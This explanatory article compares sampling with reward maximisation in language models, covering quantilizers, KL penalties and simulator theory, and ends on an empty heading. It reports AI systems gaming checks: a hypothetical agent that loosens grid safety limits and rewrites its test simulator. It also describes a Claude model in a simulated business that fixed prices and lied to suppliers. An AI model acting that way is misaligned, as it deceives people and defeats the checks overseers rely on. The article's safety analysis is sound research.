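# Sampling from a learned distribution versus maximising a score in language models

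## How a language model's output is chosen, and why the choice rule might matter

A large language model is a neural network that, given the start of a document, assigns a probability to each possible continuation. A separate rule then chooses the output. The rule may be sampling, which draws an output at random in proportion to its probability, or a search for the output that scores highest on some measure, such as a rating of how well it does a task. AI safety researchers disagree about how much the difference matters. Some argue that sampling will almost never produce a plan that scores extremely well by doing serious harm, because such plans make up a tiny share of what the model learned to write. They argue that a system maximising the score would pick such a plan. Sceptics answer that sampling gives little protection, or that the protection does not survive the further training that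 modern models go through.

### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the model's probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

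Training runs over a large body of existing text and compares, at each position, the model's probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty, or log-loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the next token was "all" and the model gave it a probability of 0.44, the loss is about 0.82; with a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.11. An algorithm adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps to lower the average loss. A model with only this training is called a base model. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) shows that lowering the log-loss is the same as looking for the parameters that make the training text most probable. The loss does not measure whether a statement is true or a plan is wise, so a high probability indicates only that a text is typical of the corpus.

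The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of the tokens before it:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

In the textbook's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has a probability of 0.77 after "all", so the probability of "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Such products shrink quickly as the text gets longer. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The most probable sequence of tosses is all heads, but over 100 tosses its probability is 0.9 to the power of 100, or roughly one in 38,000. Similarly, a random draw will almost never produce the most probable version of a long text. For questions about safety, the useful quantity is therefore the total probability of a kind of text, such as all texts that set out a workable plan, because any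 one wording has a probability close to zero.

### Ways of choosing an output

Sampling from a language model means drawing a token from the model's probabilities, adding it to the text, recomputing the probabilities, and repeating. Claude Shannon proposed the method in 1948. Although each draw picks only the next token, the resulting text is an exact draw from the model's distribution over whole texts.

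Most systems adjust the probabilities slightly before sampling, usually by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At a temperature of 100, each of the four words has a probability of 0.25. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which takes the argmax, or most probable token, at each step. Greedy decoding may not find the most probable whole text, because a likely first word can lead to unlikely continuations. Practitioners rarely use it for open-ended writing because its output tends to be generic and repetitive.

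Sampling from the unaltered distribution can produce implausible tokens. Most of the tens of thousands of tokens in a vocabulary are wrong in any given place, and together these wrong tokens hold a few per cent of the probability. Aboulalaâ calculates that if their share is 3%, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one implausible token, and everything after it builds on the mistake. Developers therefore discard the least probable tokens before each draw, using rules such as top-k and top-p, so deployed systems usually sample from a somewhat sharpened version of the learned distribution.

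Random choice can also reduce accuracy. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) examined how an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solves school arithmetic, where only a narrow set of continuations leads to the right answer. In one problem about the price of sports gear, the most probable token at a key point was 20, which led to the correct total of 115, while a less probable token, 30, led to 105. They found that accuracy fell as the temperature rose, even with the better truncation rules.

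Best-of-n combines random sampling with a search. The system samples n complete outputs, rates each with a separate measure, and keeps the one with the highest rating. When n is 1, this is plain sampling. As n grows, the rating has more influence on the output.

### Two meanings of score

Greedy decoding and best-of-n both pick the option with the highest score. In greedy decoding the score is the model's own probability, while in best-of-n it is usually a reward from outside the distribution, such as the number of software tests passed, a person's rating, or the output of a reward model. A reward model is a second network trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer.

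Maximising probability leads to the most predictable text, which is often short and bland, whereas maximising an outside reward can lead to text that the model would almost never sample. The worry about harmful plans concerns maximising a reward. Greedy decoding is fully deterministic but does not search for effective plans. Randomness is therefore a poor guide to an output's danger, which depends on which score, if any, shaped the choice and how strongly.

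### From a flawed reward to an extreme choice

A policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives a system's output or action in each situation. A plan for one task is a simple example. Designers who choose between policies by reward need a reward they can compute, and this proxy reward will differ in places from what they want.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. Among ordinary maintenance plans, fewer outages mean a better grid, so the proxy works. But the reward doesn't account for the purpose of the shutdowns. A plan that loosens the safety limits to reduce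 outages, and rewrites the simulator so that the code still passes the tests, earns an excellent proxy reward while moving the grid towards a blackout.

A narrow search may never find that plan, but a wide one will, because it covers plans of every sort, including the few for which the omission matters. Argmax then selects the plan because the omission raises its score above that of every correctly scored plan. Marklund and colleagues stress that random behaviour is safe here, since an agent acting at random would struggle to get a single code change accepted, let alone black out a region. Designers can patch any one loophole once they know of it, but there are too many to list in advance.

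Marklund and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable maximiser of a fixed reward on outcomes brings about catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what is wanted. Their main theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about similar outcomes. An extension lets outcomes within a group share a value but still assumes that the groups are independent of one another. Human preferences have more structure than this, so the theorem is best read as a precise statement of the conditions under which maximising a fixed reward leads to catastrophe.

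Not every error in a reward does this much damage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a toy case in which the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects for both true reward and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the two variances are equal, an output that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, 1 point above average in true reward. More selection still increases true reward, but by less than it increases the proxy score. Selection lowers true reward only if the errors are of another kind, for example very large on a few unusual outputs. In experiments with reward models, the same paper found that true reward rose and then fell. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), named after the maxim that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", treats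 this pattern as typical. Pursuing the proxy helps at first, then hurts once the correlation between the proxy and the true objective breaks down.

A milder outcome is that maximising the score achieves nothing. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of a model trained for legal reasoning, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 reward calculations, while the true reward stayed near zero. This is an example of reward hacking, which means obtaining a high proxy reward in a way the designers did not want. It caused no serious harm. To conclude that maximising a score leads to dangerous plans, one must also assume that those plans score even higher than the useless ones.

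People disagree about how wide a search has to be before it reaches plans that fool whatever ranks them. The online essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* argues against ranking every possible plan, because the full set is bound to include such plans. One reader objected in the comments that ruling out most plans and taking the best of the rest is still maximising over the rest, and feared that an AI built without argmax would lose to a rival built with it. The reply was that people compare perhaps three plans at a time, and that a sensible planner avoids the regions where its own judgement fails, since mistakes there would keep it from getting what it wants. The disagreement depends on how common deceptive plans are among those that a limited search would reach. Another commenter pointed out that replacing argmax with a softmax over the plans' scores may change little,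 because the top plan still has a probability near one if the gap in score is large enough.

### A running example

Suppose a user asks a model for a plan to carry out a task, and an automatic measure scores the result. The plans the model might write fall into three kinds.

| Kind of plan | Probability under the model | Score (proxy reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | 80% | 0 |
| Succeeds honestly | about 20% | 1 |
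| Succeeds by serious harm | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1.5 |

The harmful plan scores half a point higher because it delivers more of what the measure counts, and the measure does not count the harm. It is a small example of a pernicious policy, which is a policy that scores very high on the stated measure and does serious harm that the measure leaves out.

A single sample has a 0.000001 probability of being the harmful plan, and the average score of a sample is about 0.2. Argmax over all the plans always returns the harmful one. The model and the scores are the same in both cases, so the change of rule alone makes the harmful plan a million times more probable. Compromises between the two rules include best-of-n and the quantilizer, which picks at random from a top-scoring fraction of the model's outputs.

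The contrast between sampling and argmax depends on the example's assumptions. One is that the harmful plan is rare in the distribution the system samples from. The one-in-a-million figure is invented. It is the combined probability of every wording of the harmful plan, and a different prompt or different training could raise it. The example also assumes that the system samples only once. Over a million independent draws, the chance of at least one harmful plan is about 63%, even without selecting outputs by score. Argmax is dangerous here only because the harmful plan scores higher than the honest ones and the search is wide enough to include it. If the harmful plan scored 0.9 instead of 1.5, argmax would return an honest plan.

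### Reinforcement fine-tuning and KL divergence

Developers seldom release a base model as it is. They train it further, first on examples of instructions with good responses and then, usually, by reinforcement fine-tuning. In this last stage, the model generates outputs, a reward model or an automatic test scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. This changes the distribution from which later outputs are sampled. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if average reward is the only goal, the best possible model puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, or on several texts if they tie. This would happen even with a perfect reward. With the flawed reward of the running example, the resulting model would write the harmful plan every time, even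 though its output is still sampled.

To prevent such a collapse, developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the original. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If all plans of the same kind are counted as one outcome, a policy that always writes an honest plan has raised a probability of about 0.2 to 1, a divergence of 1.6 nats. One that always writes the harmful plan has raised one in a million to 1, a divergence of 13.8 nats. A coefficient, β, sets how much reward is subtracted per nat. At β = 0.1 the honest policy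 scores higher after the penalty, with 0.84 against 0.12 for the harmful one. At β = 0.01 the harmful policy scores higher, with 1.36 against 0.98.

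## The view that sampling from a predictive model avoids extreme policies

In the running example, a single sample has a one-in-a-million chance of being the harmful plan. Some writers on AI safety think purely predictive models generally behave roughly like this. Training pushes such a model to reproduce the frequencies of its corpus, and effective plans that do serious harm are rare in ordinary text. These writers think the danger comes from whatever searches for a high score, such as a later training stage that maximises reward. Their argument is about base models and needs some changes to apply to the fine-tuned assistants that most people use.

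### Simulators and simulacra

During the 2010s, writers on the safety of future AI mostly considered three designs: an agent that pursues a built-in goal, a genie that carries out orders, and an oracle that answers questions. In *Janus' simulators*, Alexander (2023) sets out the case for putting language models in a separate class. The idea comes from the pseudonymous writer Janus, whose 2022 essay gave the name "simulator" to any model trained purely to predict its data.

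A simulator in this sense is a rule for continuing text, and the characters and processes in that text are its simulacra. Janus compared the two to the laws of physics and the things they govern. A student sitting an exam may want to pass, but the laws of physics that govern the student's pen do not have that goal. Similarly, a language model can continue a story about a ruthless general without his aims becoming the network's. If the general drops out of the story, nothing in the model's training pushes it to bring him back.

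Janus inferred that a model trained for prediction can depict agents with any goal and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's ability. Better prediction does not make these agents more competent. For example, an accurate model of the games at a chess club has to include the weak players' blunders.

The claim rests on the fact that, during pretraining, a model only predicts existing documents and generates no text of its own. Its predictions don't change which document comes next, so training doesn't score their consequences. Training on consequences might reward a system for steering a conversation towards easily predicted text or for preventing its own shutdown, but pretraining on a fixed corpus rewards neither.

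The corpus looks little like the work of a single maximiser. The people who wrote it wanted incompatible things and pursued them imperfectly, and much of the text, such as the date on a web page, serves no one's plan. Where the context leaves the next word uncertain, the log-loss favours spreading probability over the possibilities. A maximiser of an outside score has no reason to randomise, except between options that tie.

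Janus made the argument conditional on the trained network being a predictor, rather than some other kind of system that happens to predict well during training. They also noted that training isn't perfectly short-sighted. The network's calculations at one position feed into its predictions at later positions, so training adjusts the earlier calculations partly to improve the later predictions.

Some readers took the essay to mean that a language model works internally by running a copy of the mind of whoever wrote the text. One critic pointed out that a model cannot handle all of its training text this way. Some web pages print a hash, a code that is practically impossible to reverse, followed by the password that produced it. The person who wrote the page already knew the password, so simulating that person does not help a model predict the password from the hash. Language models can also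 state more facts than any one author knows. Defenders replied that the claim concerns only the output. In their account, the text so far is the state of the simulation, and each sampled token moves it one step forward. This narrower reading is enough for an argument about how often harmful plans appear, but it gives no assurance about what the network computes to produce each token.

### Likelihood in place of optimality

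A researcher who had worked with Janus concluded that generative models may be safer to use than optimisers. On this account, a prompt is a condition, and the model returns likely ways of meeting it. If the prompt describes someone who needs a great many paperclips, the model will usually write about a trip to a shop, because that is a likely continuation. A system that searched for the plan yielding the most paperclips would reject the trip if another plan yielded more. The researcher also listed several ways in which the conclusion could fail.

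Training might produce an optimiser that predicts text only as a means to some other end. The researcher doubted the strength of the argument that optimisers and predictors must be very different networks, and that training for prediction is therefore unlikely to produce an optimiser. A model of text may also differ from a model of the world, and an unusual prompt may have unwelcome continuations, including some with characters who deceive.

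Predictions that affect their own truth raise another difficulty. Suppose investors trust a model so much that a share price rises whenever the model predicts a rise and falls whenever it predicts a fall. Either prediction would be correct, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the model should make. The model's output stays close to ordinary text if it draws on how people have usually reacted to forecasts, but working out which statement would make itself true is a different kind of problem, and solving it ties the output less closely to ordinary text. Developers can remove the incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions by scoring the model only on text that its predictions could not have influenced, but then they can no longer train it on people's ratings of its outputs.

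Finally, developers might turn a generative model into an optimiser by training it further. This has become the most practical of these worries because reinforcement fine-tuning is now a standard stage of development.

### From the log-loss to rare plans

The argument that sampling keeps extreme policies rare has four steps:

1. Training with the log-loss moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data.
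2. In the contexts where people ask for plans, the data rarely contain plans that score highly by doing serious harm.
3. A model that matches those frequencies gives such plans a low total probability.
4. Sampling returns each kind of plan at the rate the model assigns to it. No step compares plans by score, so a high score does not raise a plan's chance of selection.

The link between log-loss and frequencies is a short piece of mathematics. Suppose that in some context the harmful plan follows with frequency p, and the model gives it probability q. Treating the plan as a single outcome, the average loss is

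$$L(q) = -p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve is −p/q + (1−p)/(1−q), which is zero only when q equals p. The average penalty is therefore lowest only when the model reports the true frequency. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule.

Average reward has no such intermediate optimum. In the running example, a policy that writes the harmful plan with probability q and an honest plan otherwise has an average score of 1 + 0.5q. This is highest when q is 1, so training on reward alone ends in the collapse described in the previous section.

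For rare events, though, the log-loss penalises errors in the model's probability only weakly. If the true frequency is one in a million and the model assigns one in a thousand, the extra loss is about 0.001 nats per prediction. If the model assigns one in 100,000, still ten times too high, the extra loss is about seven millionths of a nat. Data are also scarce. A one-in-a-million plan has a 37% chance of not appearing at all in a million relevant documents, and the model's probability then depends on how it generalises from other text. The log-loss is therefore a good reason to expect that a rare kind of plan will not become common, but a much poorer reason to trust the model's estimate of exactly how rare it is.

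The claim that harmful plans are rare in the training data is empirical and cannot be proved mathematically. Crime fiction and military history contain many harmful plans, but fewer of them would work, and fewer still would fit the task a user has set. Experiments are needed to measure how often base models produce dangerous behaviour.

The last step of the argument requires only that raising the harmful plan's score from 1.5 to 15 would leave its probability under sampling at one in a million. Plans with good scores may still tend to be more probable, because people write more often about plans that succeed.

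### The most probable text is untypical

Proponents can also point to evidence that maximising a score gives strange results even when the score is the model's own, well-learned probability. The previous section's coin, which lands heads nine times in ten, shows why. All heads is the most probable sequence of 100 tosses, at about one in 38,000. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, with a combined probability of 13%. The probability of getting between 85 and 95 heads is about 94%.

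Sampling from this coin will therefore nearly always produce a handful of tails, while choosing the most probable sequence (the argmax) will never produce any. This happens even though the probabilities are exactly right for this coin. The argmax is untypical because it has the likelier outcome on every toss, which hardly ever happens in 100 real tosses. Information theorists call the bulk of ordinary sequences the typical set. For long sequences, nearly all the probability lies in this set, although each member is less probable than the argmax.

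Language models show the same effect. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues used several methods to continue 5,000 passages of web text with GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter model from OpenAI. One method, beam search, approximates the most probable text by keeping a fixed number of the most probable candidates at each step. The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the average log-loss per token. A perplexity of 12 means the text is about as hard to predict as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. They also counted the continuations that ended in a loop, with a phrase repeated at least three times.

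| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Given the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes, beam search with 32 candidates produced the name of a Mexican university and then repeated it over and over. The model gave human text a much lower probability per token than this repetitive output, so Holtzman and colleagues conclude that the repetition did not happen because the search missed better, more probable text. They found that each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next one, which traps the search in a loop. They also conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so informative writing repeatedly uses less predictable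 words.

The table also shows a problem for the argument from matched frequencies. Samples from the full distribution had almost twice the perplexity of human text and were often incoherent, because they contained too many of the unlikely tokens that rules such as top-p remove. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, trace some of these errors to the softmax bottleneck. The network computes the scores for its whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers, so it cannot represent every possible pattern of probabilities. They prove that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has some chance of occurring in real text.

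This guarantee applies to single tokens. A harmful plan in plain English may contain no token that the threshold would remove, so truncation does little to make such a plan rarer. However, the errors that Holtzman and colleagues saw mostly produced nonsense, which is unlikely to add up to a plan that works. GPT-2 is also weak by present standards, so its excess of unlikely tokens does not measure the excess in current systems.

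### When the most probable translation is empty

Beam search only approximates the argmax. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the true argmax for a neural network that translates English into German. Each added token lowers the probability of a text, so once their search has one complete translation, it can abandon every partial translation that is already less probable. They ran this search on all 2,169 sentences of a standard test set.

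For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, with the model stopping before it produced a word. On BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation, exact search scored 2.1 and beam search with ten candidates scored 30.3. Beam search's output remained usable because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. Two years later, *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) still described the empty string as commonly the most probable output of such models.

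An empty translation can be a model's most probable output even when its probability is very low. Suppose a model gives each token of a good 40-token translation a probability of 0.7. The whole translation then has a probability of about 0.6 in a million. If the model gives the empty translation a probability of one in a million, the empty translation is the argmax, although sampling would almost never produce it. This agrees with Stahlberg and Byrne's observation that the most probable translation was almost always empty for sentences longer than 40 tokens.

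Unlike the all-heads sequence, the empty translation is partly a mistake in the learned probabilities. Stahlberg and Byrne attribute it to a bias towards short outputs. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, on a subset of the sentences, exact search scored 37.9 against 37.0 for beam search, so maximising did no damage once the bias could no longer affect length. A larger and better translation model also returned fewer empty outputs, at 25.8%. The share may well be different in today's models, but however good a model is, its most probable long sequence can still be atypical.

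These results are limited evidence about safety. An empty translation or a looping news story is useless but not dangerous, and both experiments maximised the model's own probability, not an outside reward. They show that argmax can produce outputs outside the model's typical range, but not what a search for reward would produce. The translation result is the closer parallel to reward maximisation, because a more thorough search gave worse translations by finding outputs that were wrongly scored highly.

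The experiments also do not show that typical output is safe. A model trained on extortion letters would write typical extortion letters when sampled, because sampling reproduces whatever the training data contain.

### The simulator view after fine-tuning

Janus's 2022 essay was mainly about base models, and it left open how far training on human feedback would move a model away from simulation. Janus later listed the effect of different training methods among the questions they still wanted answered. Alexander thought that a model fine-tuned to be a helpful assistant is still a simulator, but one fixed into playing a single character, so what the assistant tells a user about itself is part of the performance.

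Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, give the most developed version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Part of their evidence is that patterns of activity inside a network that represent a concept before fine-tuning usually represent the same concept afterwards. In one OpenAI model, a pattern that strongly controlled misbehaviour after fine-tuning was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary documents.

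Experiments have shown that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also lead it to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this by saying that the insecure code is evidence about the Assistant's character, and that it fits a malicious character better than a helpful one. If they are right, the simulator view implies that a narrow change in the training data can make harmful text, including plans that were rare, more probable across many unrelated subjects, even though the model still samples its output and nobody rewarded harm.

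Fine-tuning can also break the link between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its corpus, sometimes by design. If a base model would answer a question with "yes" in 80% of samples and "no" in the rest, a good assistant should say "probably" every time. In Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), Janus described an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, whose outputs had narrowed to a few kinds of answer, and at first attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Janus later added a correction after several credible sources said that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model to imitate human demonstrations and the model outputs that raters liked best. Training a model to imitate hand-picked examples still teaches it to match the frequencies in those examples.

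Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the selected character explains. The network may be like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own, or it may have its own aims and play the Assistant only as a means to them. They ask where goal-directed behaviour comes from in cases such as a simulated business run by Claude Opus 4.6. Instructed to maximise profits, the model fixed prices with other sellers and lied to suppliers to cut its costs. A ruthless human manager might have done the same, so the behaviour fits the simulator view, but it also fits the definition of a pernicious policy if the measure is profit.

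How long the view stays useful may depend on the amount of reinforcement learning. One critic argues that when fine-tuning was brief compared with pretraining, it could plausibly do little more than select among existing characters, but that long reinforcement learning builds new mechanisms in the network. A defender of the simulator view replied that researchers cannot yet distinguish these two possibilities with their tools for looking inside networks.

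## The view that limited selection from a trusted distribution is safe: quantilizers

Plain sampling produces output only as good as the model's typical output. In the running example, four plans in five fail. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed a way to get better results without searching for the maximum. Her quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a base distribution. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work ahead of a 2016 workshop, describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximiser, provided the base distribution reflects what people would do. Taylor proved that if samples from the base distribution do little harm on average, the quantilizer's expected harm is also limited, even if the designers haven't listed the possible harms in advance.

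### Picking from the top fraction

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, written γ, a score for each output, and a value of q between 0 and 1. It works in three steps:

1. Rank the possible outputs by score.
2. Go down the ranking until the outputs have a combined probability of q under γ, and discard everything below that cut.
3. Divide the remaining probabilities by q, so that they add up to one, and draw an output at random.

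If several outputs tie at the cutoff, the quantilizer keeps only enough of their probability to bring the total to q. With q = 1, it discards nothing and samples from the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes argmax over the outputs that the base distribution can produce.

A quantilizer measures its top fraction by probability rather than by number of outputs, so a thousand rewordings of a harmful plan take up no more of that fraction than their combined probability allows.

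With q = 0.1, the top tenth in the running example contains the harmful plan, with its probability of one in a million, and otherwise only honest plans. Dividing by 0.1 raises the harmful plan to one in 100,000. Other values of q give these results:

| q | Fails | Succeeds honestly | Succeeds by serious harm | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 1 in 500,000 | 0.4 |
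| 0.2 | 0 | nearly 100% | 1 in 200,000 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | nearly 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0005 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 90% | 1 in 10 | 1.05 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0 | certain | 1.5 |

In this example, a modest amount of selection provides nearly all the benefit. Lowering q from 1 to 0.2 removes every failing plan and makes the harmful one only five times more probable. Lowering it further to 0.001 makes the harmful plan another 200 times more probable and raises the average score by just 0.0005. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, warns that raising the setting for how much risk to accept seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. An operator who watched only the average score in this table would see almost no change between q = 0.2 and q = 0.001.

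### The limit on expected cost

The guarantee follows from the third step above. The quantilizer divides the probability of each output it keeps by q and sets the rest to zero, so no output becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was:

$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}$$

Now let c(a) be the harm done by output a that the score leaves out. It is zero for a harmless output and never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all outputs gives

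$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

The expected harm from a quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm from sampling the base distribution. That is at most ten times for a 0.1-quantilizer and a hundred times for a 0.01-quantilizer. If the harmful plan in the running example does 1,000 units of harm and no other plan does any, the expected harm is 0.001 units for a plain sample, 0.01 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 1,000 for argmax.

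The proof assumes only that c is never negative, so it holds even for a cost that nobody has thought of or that an adversary has chosen to do the most damage. The designers need to trust only the average behaviour of the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A randomly chosen apple is very likely safe, even if the person choosing cannot vouch for any particular one.

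The limit also applies to outputs that hand the task to something more dangerous. Satisficing, Herbert Simon's term, means settling for any option that is good enough. A common objection to satisficing AI is that building a maximiser may be a good enough way to reach the required standard. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely do this if the base distribution makes it rare. If people in the same position would build a maximiser once in a million attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer would do so at most once in 100,000.

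### Why no other rule does better under the same limit

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected score of all policies whose expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution for every non-negative cost function.

The limit must hold for every cost, including one that falls entirely on a single output, so the policy's probability for any output a can be at most γ(a)/q. The best policy under these caps is the quantilizer, which gives the highest-scoring output as much probability as its cap allows, then does the same for the next highest, and so on until it has assigned all its probability.

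Some people have suggested skipping the top of the ranking, for example by sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles. In the running example, this would remove the harmful plan, which has the highest score. But sampling from a band that holds a tenth of the probability can still make any output inside it ten times more probable, so the worst-case guarantee is the same as for the top tenth, and the expected score is no higher. Skipping the top helps only if the designers have reason to think the harm is concentrated there.

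The theorem is therefore most relevant to designers who have a safe distribution and know almost nothing about what could go wrong outside it. If they know more about the harm, they may be able to use a rule that gives a better score at the same risk.

### Choosing how much to select

A smaller q raises the expected score but weakens the guarantee. Let k be the average hidden cost of a sample from the base distribution. The quantilizer's true value, after subtracting hidden costs, is then on average at least

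$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{score}] - \frac{k}{q}$$

In the running example, the average score is about 0.2/q for any q from 1 down to 0.2, because selection in this range only replaces failures with successes. Subtracting k/q gives a guaranteed value of (0.2 − k)/q. If k is below 0.2, lowering q improves the guarantee until q reaches 0.2, where the guarantee equals 1 − 5k. Below that point, the score barely rises while k/q keeps growing, so the guarantee gets worse, falling to 1 − 10k at q = 0.1.

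Selecting further would be worthwhile only if the harmful plan did less than half a point of damage and no other plan did any, because the harmful plan scores half a point more than an honest one. If k is above 0.2, the guarantee is negative for every q, and doing nothing may be better. Quantilizing is most useful when good outputs are fairly common and much better than average, as the honest plans are here. If the score hardly varies between outputs, selection adds risk for little gain, so plain sampling is better.

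The designers need an estimate of k to use this calculation, and rare harms are hard to estimate. *Embedded Agency* asks how anyone would obtain this estimate and where a trusted distribution would come from.

### A language model as the base distribution

When Taylor wrote, one candidate for the base distribution was human actions, weighted by how likely a person would be to take them. Language models have since provided a practical approximation for tasks whose output is text. The base model's distribution, given a prompt, serves as γ, and a reward model or an automatic test ranks the outputs.

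A system can do this selection by rejection sampling. It draws a large batch of outputs, scores them, and finds the score that only a fraction q of them exceed. It then draws new outputs until one exceeds that score, which takes 1/q draws on average. In the running example many scores are equal, so for q = 0.1 the system would accept any plan scoring above 1 and a random half of the plans scoring exactly 1. If it accepted all the tied plans, it would be a quantilizer with q = 0.2. Best-of-n is a simpler substitute whose effects are similar but not identical.

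An unselected sample from a base model is the case q = 1, and this is the exact sense in which a base model resembles a quantilizer. The bound then reduces to the claim that sampling from the model does no more expected harm than sampling from the model, so it adds no protection to what the learned distribution already provides. Taylor's theorem assumes a safe distribution and limits how much selection can increase the expected harm. It does not show that a language model is safe, though calling the model a quantilizer can suggest that it does.

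The bound is also relative to the distribution the system samples from, which may not match the behaviour of the people who wrote the training text. Log-loss does little to correct errors about rare events, so a model might make the harmful plan ten times too probable. A 0.1-quantilizer could then return that plan once in 10,000 attempts.

The paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines this gap for systems that use a divergence penalty to stay close to a trusted person's behaviour. It finds that a learned imitation of the person constrains the system less than the person's actual behaviour would. It proposes a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis about the person that remains plausible. The remaining probability goes to asking for help. If one of the plausible hypotheses is true, the imitator never overestimates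 how often the person would take an action, so a quantilizer's cap could also safely use its probabilities. However, the plausible hypotheses may disagree so much that the imitator gives every action a probability of zero.

Another approach compares several models. The algorithm in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) picks one of k models at random, draws an output from it, and computes the output's probability under all k. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k, and abstains if it has accepted nothing after a set number of rounds. Suppose two models match the running example and a third writes the harmful plan 10% of the time, with 20% honest plans and 70% failures. Sampling from a randomly chosen model would produce the harmful plan 3.3% of the time. With s = 2 and all wordings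 of a plan counted as one outcome, the harmful plan makes up about 1.05 in a million of the accepted outputs. The method fails if the models share the same fault. It does not rank outputs by usefulness, but it could make the base distribution safer before any ranking.

Selection may also achieve little when the model is extremely accurate. Such a model of one person in a known situation might assign nearly all its probability to one action. The best tenth of its outputs would then be almost the same as the rest, and a much smaller q would mostly select the model's own errors. This problem is usually smaller for language models, because a short prompt fits many possible writers and leaves their next words uncertain.

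Current work on language models often makes an assumption close to Taylor's. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a reward model chooses among N samples from a language model, and its ratings are accurate only on typical samples. The paper lowers each response's rating in proportion to how unusual the response is, whereas a quantilizer keeps the ranking and limits its influence on the choice. In the running example, a deduction of more than half a point would put the harmful plan below the honest ones, and even argmax would then be safe. This works only if the plan is measured as unusual, while Taylor's bound holds even for a harmful plan that looks completely ordinary.

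### When hidden effects can be good as well as bad

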